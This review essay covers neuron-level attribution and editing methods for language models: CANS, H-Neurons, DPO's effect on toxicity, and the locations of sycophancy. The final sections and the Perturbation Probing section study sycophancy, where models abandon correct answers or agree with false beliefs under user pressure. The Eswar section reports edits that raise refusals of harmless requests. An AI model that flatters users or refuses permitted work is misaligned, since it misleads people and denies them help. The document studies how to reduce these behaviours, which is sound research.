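For a trait edit, the amount added to a neuron matters more than the neuron's activation. DPN-LE adds γ × sᵢ, where sᵢ is the mean difference, so its estimated effect on L is γ × sᵢ × ∂L/∂aᵢ. The three invented neurons from earlier had mean differences of 0.05 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.9 for C. Suppose their gradients for a typically extraverted word are 0.5, 0.01 and 0.1. At γ = 1, the estimated effects are 0.025 for A, 0.01 for B and 0.09 for C, so B has the smallest estimated effect despite having the largest mean difference.

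The result depends on what L measures. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, point out that some neurons raise the probability of right and wrong answers alike, so they use the probability of the correct option relative to the three wrong ones. For extraversion, L could similarly be the log-probability of an extraverted reply minus that of an introverted reply to the same question.

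The sign of a neuron's effect matters as well. Li and colleagues separate "good" neurons, which help with a task, from "bad" ones, which hinder it, and discard any that help on some examples and hinder on others. They can then amplify the good neurons and silence the bad ones. Ranking by absolute value would mix the two groups, so doubling all the selected neurons would strengthen both helpful and harmful effects.

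A gradient is also only a local slope, so it can understate a neuron's effect when the output has levelled off. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) and the activation a is 6. The probability is 0.9975 and the slope is about 0.0025, so activation times gradient gives 0.015. Setting the neuron to zero would lower the probability to 0.5, a drop of 0.4975. Integrated gradients, the method that Li and colleagues adapt, average the slope over many values between zero and the current activation, then multiply that average by the activation. In this example they give the correct 0.4975. They require one backward pass for each step of the average.

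Gradient-based scores can find very small sets of neurons when the behaviour is narrow. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used them to find about 100 MLP neurons that were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. Personality affects word choice throughout a reply, so controlling it may well take more neurons.

### Deleting what each score ranks lowest

Eswar and colleagues tested seven scores for choosing which parts of a model to remove. With each score, they rated the rows of the weight matrices in the attention and MLP blocks, zeroed the lowest-scoring 30%, and measured perplexity on ordinary text. Zeroing a row in either of the two matrices that feed the MLP neurons silences one neuron. Rows in the other matrices have different roles, so the 30% figure does not give the share of MLP neurons silenced.

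Two of the scores were integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards from the output and divides the credit for it among the units in each layer. A third score combined their rankings. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Its last column shows how closely the ranking from 8 texts matched the ranking from 128, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Score | Perplexity after deletion | Match between rankings |
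|---|---|---|
| LRP and integrated gradients combined | 66 | 0.945 |
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 0.965 |
| LRP | 830 | 0.913 |
| Average activation | 139,874 | 0.994 |
| Weight size times activation size | 360,083 | 0.9998 |

The three attribution scores did far better than the others in all five models tested. The two most repeatable rankings in the table performed worst.

Even the best of these edits left the model performing poorly. After deletion by the combined score, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 39% on eight standard tasks, compared with about 28% for the scores that don't use attribution. Some of attribution's advantage comes from choosing the right layers. When Eswar and colleagues removed the same number of rows from each layer as LRP did but picked the rows at random, perplexity was 459, better than the 830 with LRP's choice of rows. For integrated gradients, the same control raised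 perplexity from 98 to 1,301, so the choice of rows within each layer clearly mattered there.

This test scored neurons by the average size of their activation, without contrasting two sets of text. DPN-LE uses a large mean difference to select neurons, so the result gives reason for caution about its selection but doesn't test it directly.

In a second experiment, Eswar and colleagues looked for rows whose removal would make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse harmful requests more often. They scored each row by its effect on the first word of the reply, this time comparing harmful prompts with matched harmless ones, and subtracted a penalty for rows important to ordinary language. For requests involving hate or crime, all three attribution scores produced edits that raised refusals to between 82% and 95%. The unedited model refused 49% of the hate requests. Removing rows chosen by average activation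 lowered that figure to 12%.

LRP and integrated gradients produced the same behaviour with almost entirely different rows. The rows in both methods' top 1% made up only 3% to 6% of the combined set, so each method shared about 6% to 11% of its rows with the other. The choice of rows still mattered. When Eswar and colleagues removed the same number of random rows from each layer, refusals of hate requests averaged 27%, compared with 81% for the rows that LRP chose. Many different sets can evidently produce the same behaviour, so researchers can look for one that does less damage.

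These edits damaged the model considerably. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by only 2 to 4, but GSM8K accuracy fell by 22 to 34 percentage points. A penalty based on ordinary text did not prevent this drop in arithmetic accuracy. The model also refused 57% to 88% of a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, up from 30%.

### Which scores find groups that matter

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, compared scores on MLP neurons themselves. For each of a million prompts, they picked the five neurons in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B that scored highest at the last token. They then searched for "communities", groups of up to 128 neurons that were repeatedly picked together.

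A community explained a prompt if it passed three tests in one or more layers. First, zeroing the community had to change the next-token probabilities a lot (a KL divergence of at least 0.7). Second, zeroing all the MLP neurons in those layers, except a few that rank among the highest-scoring on more than 20% of prompts, had to do the same. Third, zeroing all the neurons there except the community and those few had to leave the probabilities nearly unchanged (a divergence of at most 0.2). The table gives the share of about 850,000 prompts that the first 10,000 communities explained.

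| Score used to pick neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient | 9.04% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of output vector | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation | 2.53% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.91% |

Accounting for the length of the output vector, as Gao and colleagues do when they search for hallucination neurons, made almost no difference. A vector's length doesn't indicate whether its direction is useful to later layers, and the gradient supplies that information.

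The shuffled communities are a harder baseline than random neurons. Shilov and colleagues made them by swapping neurons between the communities found using activation times gradient, so they consist of influential neurons in the wrong groups. The activation scores could therefore do better than truly random neurons and still do worse than this baseline. The test also suits gradients, because it measures changes in the next token, which is what the gradient predicts. It covers general text and single tokens, and the researchers did not look for traits.

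Scoring neurons one at a time can make each member of a group look dispensable, even when removing the whole group changes the output substantially. In one community, six neurons in six layers make the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". On 100 prompts, Shilov and colleagues zeroed the other MLP neurons in those layers, apart from the few that often rank highly, and then removed members of the community. The divergence from the normal prediction was 0.06 with all six neurons present and between 0.06 and 0.07 with any one removed, but it rose to 4.56 with all six removed.

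### Doubling ten neurons

*Perturbation Probing* used a cheaper score to make models correct false premises more often, as when a user says that the capital of France is London. The score needs no gradients:

score of neuron i = (d · vᵢ) × Δaᵢ

Here d is the direction in the residual stream that raises the score of "No" relative to "Yes", and Δaᵢ is the change in neuron i's activation between a prompt with a true premise and one with a false premise. The first factor includes only the direct path from the neuron to the output, whereas a gradient would also include effects through later layers.

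The researchers took the ten highest-scoring neurons and doubled their activations. The table shows how many false premises each model corrected.

| Model and questions | Unedited | Ten neurons doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 16 prompts used to find the neurons | 9 | 14 |
| Qwen3-4B, 50 new prompts | 22 | 36 |
| Qwen3-4B, 200 TruthfulQA prompts | 98 | 126 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 200 TruthfulQA prompts | 103 | 176 |

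The edit also worked on new questions, although the gain in Qwen3-4B fell from 31 percentage points on the original prompts to 28 on the new ones and 14 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Multiplying the activations by five made the text less coherent.

These figures don't show that the model got better at telling true from false. The score picks neurons that favour "No", and a model that said "No" to everything would correct every false premise. A fair test would include true premises and count how many the edited model wrongly rejected.

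In Qwen3.5-2B, setting ten neurons to zero cut corrections on TruthfulQA from 51.5% to none. Setting 20 to zero also stopped the model from abandoning its own correct answers when a user objected, which it had done on 11 of 30 questions. The paper concludes that the neurons make the model second-guess what it has just read, whether that is a user's mistake or its own correct answer. Doubling them might therefore make the model more likely to abandon correct answers when a user objects.

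The effects of single neurons weren't additive, either. In the 2B model, zeroing one of the neurons changed the response on one prompt and zeroing another changed it on two, but zeroing both together changed it on five.

This simpler score sometimes did better than gradients. In a comparison on a different behaviour, gradients found more influential neurons in Llama models, but perturbation probing did better in Qwen3-4B.

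### Some neurons will always rank highest

A sceptic could say that this is unsurprising. A model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, and those ranked highest by gradient are bound to affect the output, even if neurons have no organised roles. Shifting a model's answers by editing the top ten would then not be evidence that those neurons have anything special to do with the trait.

The usual way to avoid selecting neurons that affect every reply, whatever the subject, is to multiply each neuron's gradient by the difference in its activation between contrasting samples. Such neurons have a large gradient but a small difference, so they rank lower. The neurons ranked highest should both respond to the contrast and affect the reply. Testing them on new prompts and comparing them with random neurons removes some of the remaining doubt.

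I expect a random-neuron control to be too easy to beat, since random neurons mostly have small gradients. A better control would edit neurons with equally large gradients but small differences between the samples.

Shilov and colleagues came close to this by keeping the influential neurons and shuffling only how they were grouped into communities. The shuffled communities explained 2.91% of prompts, compared with 9.94% for the unshuffled ones.

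The objection matters more for claims about where a trait is located than for editing. Making a model more agreeable requires neurons that change its replies without damaging anything else, but they don't have to be the only neurons that would work. For editing, the main problem with an influence score is that it doesn't measure that damage.

### How CANS divides up the change

*CANS* (October 2026) estimates a benefit and a drawback for every MLP neuron, then calculates how much to scale each one.

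1. **Collect examples.** The model answers a set of prompts, and the researchers keep answers that show the behaviour they want to promote or suppress. Another model marks the words that carry it. For the question of what bears wear when they fight in the wild, the marked words are "do not wear clothing".
2. **Estimate the benefit, gⱼ.** This is activation times gradient for the log-probability of the marked words, added up over all the tokens in an example and averaged over examples. When the aim is to suppress the words, the sign is reversed. A positive g means that amplifying the neuron should help, and a negative g means that weakening it should.
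3. **Estimate the cost, Fⱼ.** The model writes four continuations of up to 64 tokens for each of a set of Wikipedia passages. F is the average squared sensitivity of their log-probabilities to the neuron's multiplier, the same quantity that appears in the formula for output drift.
4. **Set a budget, ε.** The total cost, ½ Σⱼ (Fⱼ + λ)Δαⱼ², may not exceed it. Here Δαⱼ is the change in the neuron's multiplier, and λ is a small constant, set to the median F.
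5. **Calculate the changes.** The best use of the budget is

Δαⱼ = c × gⱼ/(Fⱼ + λ), with c = √(2ε / Σₖ gₖ²/(Fₖ + λ))

The formula follows from comparing the effects of a small further change to each neuron's multiplier. Per unit of change, increasing Δαⱼ adds gⱼ to the benefit and (Fⱼ + λ)Δαⱼ to the penalty. If the ratio of added benefit to added penalty were higher for one neuron than for another, shifting some of the change to the first would give more benefit for the same total penalty. At the best solution the ratio is therefore the same for all neurons, which makes each Δαⱼ proportional to gⱼ/(Fⱼ + λ).

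The constant λ prevents extreme changes to neurons that seem harmless to edit. With g = 0.01 and F = 0.001, the ratio g/F is 10. Adding a λ of 0.1 to F reduces the ratio to about 0.1.

For safety and toxicity, CANS also keeps every multiplier between 0.25 and 1.75. It then multiplies each output vector in the stored weights by its neuron's multiplier, so the edited model runs as fast as the original. The estimates of the damage from editing don't depend on the behaviour, so researchers can reuse them for other edits to the same model.

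### A worked example with two neurons

Suppose neuron X strongly affects both the marked words and ordinary text, while neuron Y affects the marked words less and ordinary text hardly at all. Let λ be 0.1 and the budget 0.0375.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit, g | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Cost, F | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| g/(F + λ) | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Change in multiplier | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Predicted gain | 0.05 | 0.10 |
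| Share of the budget used | 0.0125 | 0.025 |

The sum of g²/(F + λ) is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so c = √(0.075/0.3) = 0.5. CANS multiplies X by 1.1 and Y by 1.5, for a total predicted gain of 0.15.

A method that ranked neurons by benefit alone and edited only the top one would choose X. To reach the same gain of 0.15, it would have to multiply X by 1.3, causing damage of 0.1125, three times the limit. Raising both multipliers by the same amount would reach that gain with damage of about 0.062. Most of the change should go to Y, even though its benefit is less than half of X's.

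The budget has diminishing returns. Every change grows with the square root of ε, so doubling the predicted gain takes four times the budget.

### What CANS achieved

The researchers tested CANS on harmful answers, toxic text and hallucination. They measured capability as the average of IFEval, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks). The gradient-only comparison ranks neurons by g and scales the top 8,000 equally, or the top 1,000 for hallucination. H-Neurons, Gao and colleagues' method, scales down a small set of neurons chosen by a classifier. Each cell gives the rate of the unwanted behaviour, then capability, both in per cent, at the setting where that rate was lowest.

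| Behaviour and model | Unedited | CANS | Gradient only | H-Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 14.00 / 68.87 | 1.00 / 65.31 | 1.25 / 60.31 | 8.25 / 63.64 |
| Toxicity, Llama-2-7B | 37.33 / 36.48 | 16.50 / 37.89 | 17.00 / 36.15 | 32.33 / 34.89 |
| Hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.75 / 73.07 | 0.75 / 73.01 | 3.25 / 68.77 | 0.25 / 55.65 |
| Harmful answers, Qwen3-4B | 15.50 / 74.48 | 1.75 / 73.37 | 1.50 / 71.55 | 16.75 / 74.28 |
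| Toxicity, Qwen3-4B | 19.17 / 74.48 | 1.00 / 74.96 | 4.33 / 72.77 | 16.83 / 75.28 |
| Hallucination, Qwen3-4B | 32.50 / 74.79 | 29.75 / 74.90 | 30.00 / 74.39 | 28.50 / 74.12 |

When used to edit hallucination in Llama-3.1, CANS lowered the model's average capability score by 0.06 points and H-Neurons lowered it by 17.42. Their hallucination rates of 0.75% and 0.25% correspond to three wrong answers and one on the 400-question test. Each capability average has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the 17.42-point loss is clearly real, but the 0.06-point loss is indistinguishable from no change.

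In Llama-3, CANS and the gradient-only method reached almost the same rate of harmful answers, but CANS lowered capability by 3.56 points and the gradient-only method lowered it by 8.56. Choosing neurons by their influence on the behaviour was enough to change it, and also accounting for the loss of capability more than halved the damage.

CANS edits far more neurons than any other method in the table. It gives every MLP neuron its own multiplier, which in Llama-3.1-8B means 458,752 neurons, compared with 1,000 for the gradient-only edit and 68 for H-Neurons. Yet on hallucination, CANS lost only 0.06 points of capability, while the gradient-only edit lost 4.30 and H-Neurons lost 17.42. Multiplying the 68 H-Neurons by 0.25 instead of zero gave a hallucination rate of 3.25%, the same as the gradient-only edit, but still reduced capability by 8.38 points, nearly twice as much. Editing more neurons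 therefore doesn't have to do more damage, provided that most of the edits are very small.

Most of CANS's changes are small. In the safety and toxicity experiments, at most 0.35% of neurons reached the limits on their multipliers. Without those limits, a few multipliers would have changed far more, by as much as 42 in Qwen3-4B's toxicity edit.

In Qwen3-4B, raising the budget from about 0.02 to 1.67 lowered the rate of harmful answers from 10.00% to 1.75% and reduced capability by only 0.68 points. The budget therefore sets the strength of the edit, as γ does in DPN-LE, but unlike γ it is directly linked to the expected drift.

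### Where CANS may fall short

The experiments don't show which part of CANS reduces the damage. CANS changes more neurons than the gradient-only edit and also weights each change by the damage it does. Applying the CANS formula to only the 8,000 neurons in the gradient-only edit would separate these two effects. If most of the advantage remained, it would come from the weighting, and editing a small set of neurons could work nearly as well as editing the whole model.

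CANS also assumes that the damage from editing one neuron doesn't depend on which others are edited. It stores only one damage estimate per neuron, because storing every interaction between 458,752 neurons would take more than 200 billion numbers. This could underestimate the damage from editing neurons that can replace each other. For example, removing any one of the six neurons that determine the word after "an" seems to do little damage because the others can replace it, but weakening all six together would do much more. The formula is also least reliable for large changes, and the hallucination edits had no limit on the multipliers.

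The estimate of how much damage an edit does uses Wikipedia text, which contains little step-by-step arithmetic. CANS gave similar results when the researchers estimated damage from instruction-following prompts instead. But Eswar and colleagues' edits lowered GSM8K scores by at least 22 points while barely raising perplexity on ordinary text, and the CANS experiments did not include GSM8K. Adding worked arithmetic problems to the reference text would raise the estimated damage from changing neurons that matter to arithmetic.

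Some of the improvement on hallucination could come from the model becoming more cautious, because the marked answers in the training examples include "I don't know" and the test counts a truthful answer as good even if it tells the user nothing. In Qwen3-4B, neither CANS nor any method it was compared with lowered the hallucination rate by more than four points. The paper suggests that marking a few words may be too little guidance for hallucination, which depends on what the model knows.

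Personality could raise the same difficulty. A toxic reply often contains an insult that one can mark, but agreeableness may show in the length of an answer, the order of its points, or what it leaves out. One could instead take g from the difference between the log-probabilities of a whole agreeable answer and a whole disagreeable answer to the same question. The resulting multipliers could then be applied first to DPN-LE's 1,424 neurons and then to the whole model. Comparing the two edits at equal trait scores would show whether a personality edit benefits from being spread as widely as CANS spreads its changes.

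## Testing whether the selected neurons are where the trait lies

Very different sets of neurons can produce the same behaviour when edited, so a successful edit doesn't show that the trait lies in the neurons it changed. A phrase like "hallucination neurons" can stand for any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- **The neurons predict the trait.** A classifier that sees only their activations should recognise the trait in new samples, and do so better than one that sees an equal number of random neurons.
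- **Changing the neurons changes the trait.** Raising and lowering their activations should move the trait in opposite directions, by more than the same edit to random neurons, while the model still works normally.
- **The trait lies in these neurons and not elsewhere.** Without them the trait should disappear, and no other set of similar size should do the same job.

Neurons can respond selectively to a concept without controlling whether the model expresses it. When Wu and colleagues clamped the MLP neurons that responded most selectively to a concept, the output got worse but didn't turn towards the concept. They could steer the model with a direction across the whole population of activations. Attention heads can also change with a trait without having much effect on it. In *Gotta Catch them all*, the attention pattern of one head in layer 26 changed more than any other head's when the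 model became sycophantic, but removing that head barely affected the output.

### How H-Neurons were found

The best-studied example is Gao and colleagues' December 2025 work on hallucination. They kept 1,000 trivia questions that a model answered correctly in all ten attempts and 1,000 that it got wrong every time. For each response, they measured each neuron's contribution, defined as the length of the vector it writes relative to that of the block's whole output. They averaged this separately over the tokens that state the answer and over the remaining tokens.

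That gives two lists of contributions per response, or 4,000 in all. A logistic regression then learns to pick out the 1,000 lists that come from the answer tokens of wrong responses. The other 3,000 count as negatives, so a neuron that is active in every factual answer, or throughout a wrong response, is of little use to the classifier. (The paper's printed formula has the labels for right and wrong answers swapped, but its text describes the version given here.)

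The regression gives neuron j a weight θⱼ and minimises

prediction error + λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|

The second term is an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. Gao and colleagues call the neurons left with positive weights H-Neurons. These make up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons in a model. Llama-3.1-8B has about nine, and Mistral-7B has about 160.

The number of selected neurons depends on λ, so a small set is partly a result of how λ was chosen. Gao and colleagues chose the value that maximised the sum of the classifier's accuracy on held-out data and the model's accuracy on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. When *CANS* applied their method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it selected 68 neurons instead of nine.

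There is good evidence that H-Neurons predict wrong answers. On new TriviaQA questions, the H-Neuron classifiers were right 70% to 84% of the time, 14 to 20 percentage points better than classifiers built on equal numbers of random neurons. But the random-neuron classifiers also beat the 50% expected from guessing. They reached 56.1% with nine neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and 61.7% with about 160 in Mistral-7B. On questions about things that don't exist, Mistral's random neurons reached 80.9%. Evidently, many parts of the network carry some information about whether an answer is wrong.

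### What scaling them did

To test whether the H-Neurons control over-compliance, Gao and colleagues scaled the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Over-compliance generally rose with the scaling factor on all four tests, which covered false premises, misleading context, user objections and harmful requests. The average slope was 3.03 for the three smaller models and 2.40 for the three larger ones. If those slopes are in percentage points per unit of the scaling factor, going from 0 to 3 raised compliance by about nine and seven points respectively.

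In Gemma-3-4B, however, sycophancy rose at first but fell as the multiplier increased further. Gao and colleagues attribute this to activations leaving their normal range.

They describe no random-neuron control for this experiment, although they used one for detection. This omission matters because ordinary damage to the model can look like over-compliance. A less accurate model will more often replace a correct answer with a wrong one, and random edits can also weaken refusals, as Eswar and colleagues found. Suppression and amplification pushed compliance in opposite directions, which suggests that damage is not the whole explanation, but a control would show how much of the effect is specific to these neurons.

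### Why a sparse classifier can't settle localisation

Suppose two neurons always make equal contributions, and a classifier needs a total weight of 2 on them. The weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all give the same predictions. The L1 penalty is 2 in each case, so small chance variations in the data determine which neuron is kept. An L2 penalty, which adds up squared weights, is 4, 4 and 2, so it is lowest when the weight is shared equally.

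An L1 classifier may likewise keep one of 20 similar neurons and drop the other 19, even though any of them would have worked, which makes the one it keeps look more important than the rest. This can easily happen with 4,000 training examples and several hundred thousand neurons.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, from September 2026, tested for this in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. Each has 348,160 MLP neurons, of which the classifiers kept between two and nine. In Gemma, the classifiers detected hallucinations well on TriviaQA (AUROC 0.81) and on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions (0.97), but much less well on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine (0.63).

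The researchers then applied five checks. The table shows the first three, all on Gemma, with the level at which they consider localisation doubtful. Here they used a second TriviaQA run, which selected ten neurons instead of nine.

| Check | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open | Doubtful if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons with a correlation above 0.7 to an unselected one | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 | above 30% |
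| Average Jaccard similarity between resampled runs | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 | below 0.7 |
| Selected neurons also ranked at the top with an L2 penalty | 10% | 25% | 0% | below 50% |

Every result casts doubt on the claim that the trait lies in the selected neurons. In the first row, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a close substitute that the classifier left out. It would help to know how many randomly chosen neurons also have one. If most do, the finding describes MLP neurons in general, though it would still undermine any claim that these 22 are unique.

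For the second row, the researchers drew five new training sets by sampling the original one with replacement and repeated the selection on each. Jaccard similarity is the number of neurons two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. Two sets of equal size with Jaccard similarity J share a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of their neurons. The results correspond to shared fractions of about 64%, 82% and 62%, so on two of the three datasets more than a third of the selected neurons changed when the researchers resampled the same data.

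The third check is harder to interpret. One would expect low agreement if the L2 penalty spread weight over groups of similar neurons, leaving each with a small share. But L2 weights also depend on the scale of the inputs, and neurons with large contributions can rank highly for that reason alone. Standardising every neuron's contribution before fitting both classifiers would remove this difference.

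The researchers describe their cutoffs as empirical guidelines. Moving them a little would rescue the stability result on BioASQ, but not much else.

### The random-neuron control

The original scaling experiment lacked the fourth check. The researchers set the selected neurons to zero or doubled them, then graded the answers to 500 questions, with five random seeds. They did the same to random neurons from the same layers. The table shows the percentage of answers graded correct.

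| Neurons edited | Gemma, TriviaQA | MedGemma, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | 48.6 |
| Selected neurons, set to zero | 47.2 | 47.7 |
| Selected neurons, doubled | 49.0 | 46.7 |
| Random neurons | 48.2 | 50.4 |

Suppression lowered accuracy by 2.4 points in Gemma (p < 0.001) and 0.9 points in MedGemma (p = 0.026). These p-values come from comparing the suppressed model with the unedited one, so they don't test whether suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy more than suppressing random ones, though the paper calls the result a causal effect beyond the random baseline.

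The raw figures make that doubtful. In Gemma, editing random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, more than half the effect of editing the selected ones. In MedGemma, it raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the change from editing the selected neurons. Editing a few arbitrary neurons can evidently move accuracy by a point or two.

If these neurons promote hallucination, suppressing and amplifying them should have opposite effects, but both lowered accuracy in both models. Suppression could have lowered accuracy by making the models more cautious, since the grader counted refusals as wrong. The researchers also kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, while Gao and colleagues kept only those with positive weights, so some of the suppressed neurons may be more active in correct answers. General damage to the models would also explain the results. The researchers didn't test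 general capability, but they name doing so as the most important follow-up.

So this experiment adds little evidence that the selected neurons control the trait. The main evidence is still the larger changes in compliance that Gao and colleagues found, which were not compared with the effect of editing random neurons.

### Overlap across datasets

The fifth check is whether searches that start from different questions find the same neurons. In Gemma, the TriviaQA and BioASQ sets shared four neurons, and the TriviaQA and NQ-Open sets shared one. BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none, so no neuron appeared in all three. Four shared neurons out of 348,160 is far more than chance would produce, so the selection isn't arbitrary. One neuron in layer 16 appeared for both TriviaQA and BioASQ in Gemma and again for BioASQ in MedGemma, so it is a good candidate for testing on its own.

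The classifiers transferred across datasets better than the neuron selections did. The classifier trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.81 on BioASQ, although the neurons selected on the two datasets did not overlap. Both groups of neurons must therefore carry some of the same information about whether a biomedical answer is wrong, so it is hard to argue that the information lies in either group alone.

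Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found much worse transfer. They trained classifiers in six domains on five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The classifiers' average AUROC was 0.783 in the domain they were trained on and 0.563 in other domains (0.5 is chance). They conclude that hallucination involves different neurons for different kinds of knowledge.

Their domains differ more from one another than three sets of factual questions do, and include labelling the sentiment of financial news, judging whether an action is moral, and finding security flaws in code. Their study counts a wrong answer to any of these as a hallucination, but mislabelling a sentence as positive has little in common with inventing a date. The transfer may be poor partly because wrong answers aren't a single behaviour.

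Their stability test supports the same conclusion as the September re-examination. When they changed only the random seed, the selected sets had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.467, which means that about a third of a set's neurons were replaced. Vaddi and Vaddi take this as confirmation that the neurons reflect a real signal. The overlap does suggest that a signal exists, but the sets vary too much to locate it well.

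### Where toxicity training acts

Another way to test localisation is to measure how much of a behavioural change caused by training can be attributed to a chosen set of neurons. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej et al., 2025) does this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response in each pair over the other. Earlier work had attributed DPO's effect on toxicity mainly to the weakening of a few toxic neurons.

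Yang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic text from the residual stream and used its weights as a toxicity direction. They defined toxic neurons as the 256 whose output vectors aligned most closely with this direction. In the model before DPO, they set only those neurons' activations to their average values after DPO. If the toxic neurons explained the effect of DPO, this should have removed most of the toxicity. The table gives the average toxicity score, from 0 to 1, of replies to 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxicity.

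| | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| 256 toxic neurons changed | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Four large groups changed | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons account for 2.5% of DPO's effect in Gemma, 3% in Llama, 16.5% in Mistral and 24% in GPT-2. The rest comes from small shifts in most of the MLP neurons. The output vectors hardly changed direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the vectors before and after training.

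The four groups in the last row contain every neuron whose change in activation during DPO moved the model away from the toxicity direction, which is 52% to 58% of all the neurons. Yang and colleagues divide them by whether the output vector points towards or away from toxicity, and by whether the activation was positive or negative before training. DPO lowered the activations of neurons pointing towards toxicity and raised those of neurons pointing away. Changing all four groups reproduced between 85% and 121% of DPO's effect. The figure can exceed 100% because the edit leaves out the neurons whose changes moved the model towards toxicity, which are nearly half of the total.

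The four groups together contain from about 58,000 neurons in GPT-2 to 239,000 in Llama. Comparing them with a set of 256 neurons doesn't show how quickly the effect grows between those sizes. Adding neurons in order of their contribution and plotting the toxicity score would show whether 5% of them are enough or half are needed. The experiment also shows where DPO made its changes, which may not be where the toxicity came from. A few neurons could produce most of a model's insults while training counteracts them with thousands of small changes elsewhere.

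Yang and colleagues then made a similar edit without any training. They took the 55% of neurons most closely aligned with the toxicity direction, positively or negatively, and changed each activation by 1% in the direction that lowers toxicity. In Llama, toxicity fell from 0.496 to 0.241, the same as with DPO. Log perplexity rose only from 1.94 to 1.96, so, as with *CANS*, a great many tiny changes left predictions on ordinary text nearly intact. But a measure of word overlap with real Wikipedia text fell from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO.

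### Three locations for sycophancy

Sycophancy is a good test case because researchers have found it in several places. *Perturbation Probing* made models correct more false premises by doubling ten MLP neurons. *A Few Bad Neurons* fine-tuned about 3% of the units in selected layers, although those units were probably coordinates of the residual stream rather than MLP neurons.

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) give evidence that sycophancy lies in attention heads rather than MLP neurons. They asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B factual questions, then replied that the answer didn't seem right and asked if the model was sure. A classifier using the output of a single MLP block in Gemma detected with 97.3% accuracy whether the model was giving in. They then subtracted the classifier's direction from the activations to stop the model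 from giving in. The table shows how often the model abandoned a correct answer.

| Edit | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| MLP, classifier's direction | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| MLP, random direction | 42.6% | 44.7% |
| Attention heads, classifier's direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |

In the MLP blocks, the classifier's direction did no better than a random one, even though the classifier was almost perfectly accurate. In the attention heads, the classifier's direction cut Llama's rate by half. The Gemma result is much less certain. The percentages fit a test set of about 164 questions, so the drop from 40.7% to 34.4% would be from 35 reversals out of 86 to 31 out of 90.

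This experiment moved whole MLP outputs along one direction, so it doesn't rule out an effect from editing selected neurons. But it shows that high classification accuracy is weak evidence of where an edit will work.

Other studies of attention find heads in roughly the same location, but those heads do different jobs. The heads that Genadi and colleagues steered attend strongly to the user's disagreement and seem to help the model give in. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found heads that reduce sycophancy by carrying a signal that a statement is false. Zeroing 13 such heads in Gemma-2-2B raised agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging isolated statements went from 69% to 70%. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) distinguishes ten heads that carry the user's opinion, in the lower half of a model,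 from ten that retrieve the answer, in the upper half.

*Not Just RLHF* (2026) compared attention and MLP blocks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under pressure from other AI agents that all gave the wrong answer, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.764. The researchers ran the model with and without this pressure, then copied internal values from the run without pressure into the run with it. Copying them at layer 12 or earlier had no effect, while copying them at layer 18 or later recovered 96.8% of the lost probability, so the drop arose between those layers. Attention outputs in layers 14 to 18 accounted for the drop. Copying any single MLP block had no measurable effect, with every estimate below 0.017.

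The third location is a single MLP weight matrix. *Belief Without Justification*, Noël's paper for an ICML 2026 workshop, reports this for ten of eleven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple parts, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction, scaled by a strength called a singular value. Shrinking the part or parts of one matrix with the largest singular values lowered sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points, and enlarging them raised it by 18 points on prompts with no user opinion. Mistral-7B-v0.3 was the exception, as Noël had predicted from its singular values, which suggested that compliance was spread over many parts.

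A companion paper, *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, describes the measure as a forced choice. A model that chose at random between two options would score 50%, which might explain some of the smaller reductions but not the largest, since a fall of 77 points leaves at most 23%. The matrix amplifies the dominant part most, so shrinking it could affect much more than sycophancy. Shrinking an equally strong part in another layer would be a suitable control.

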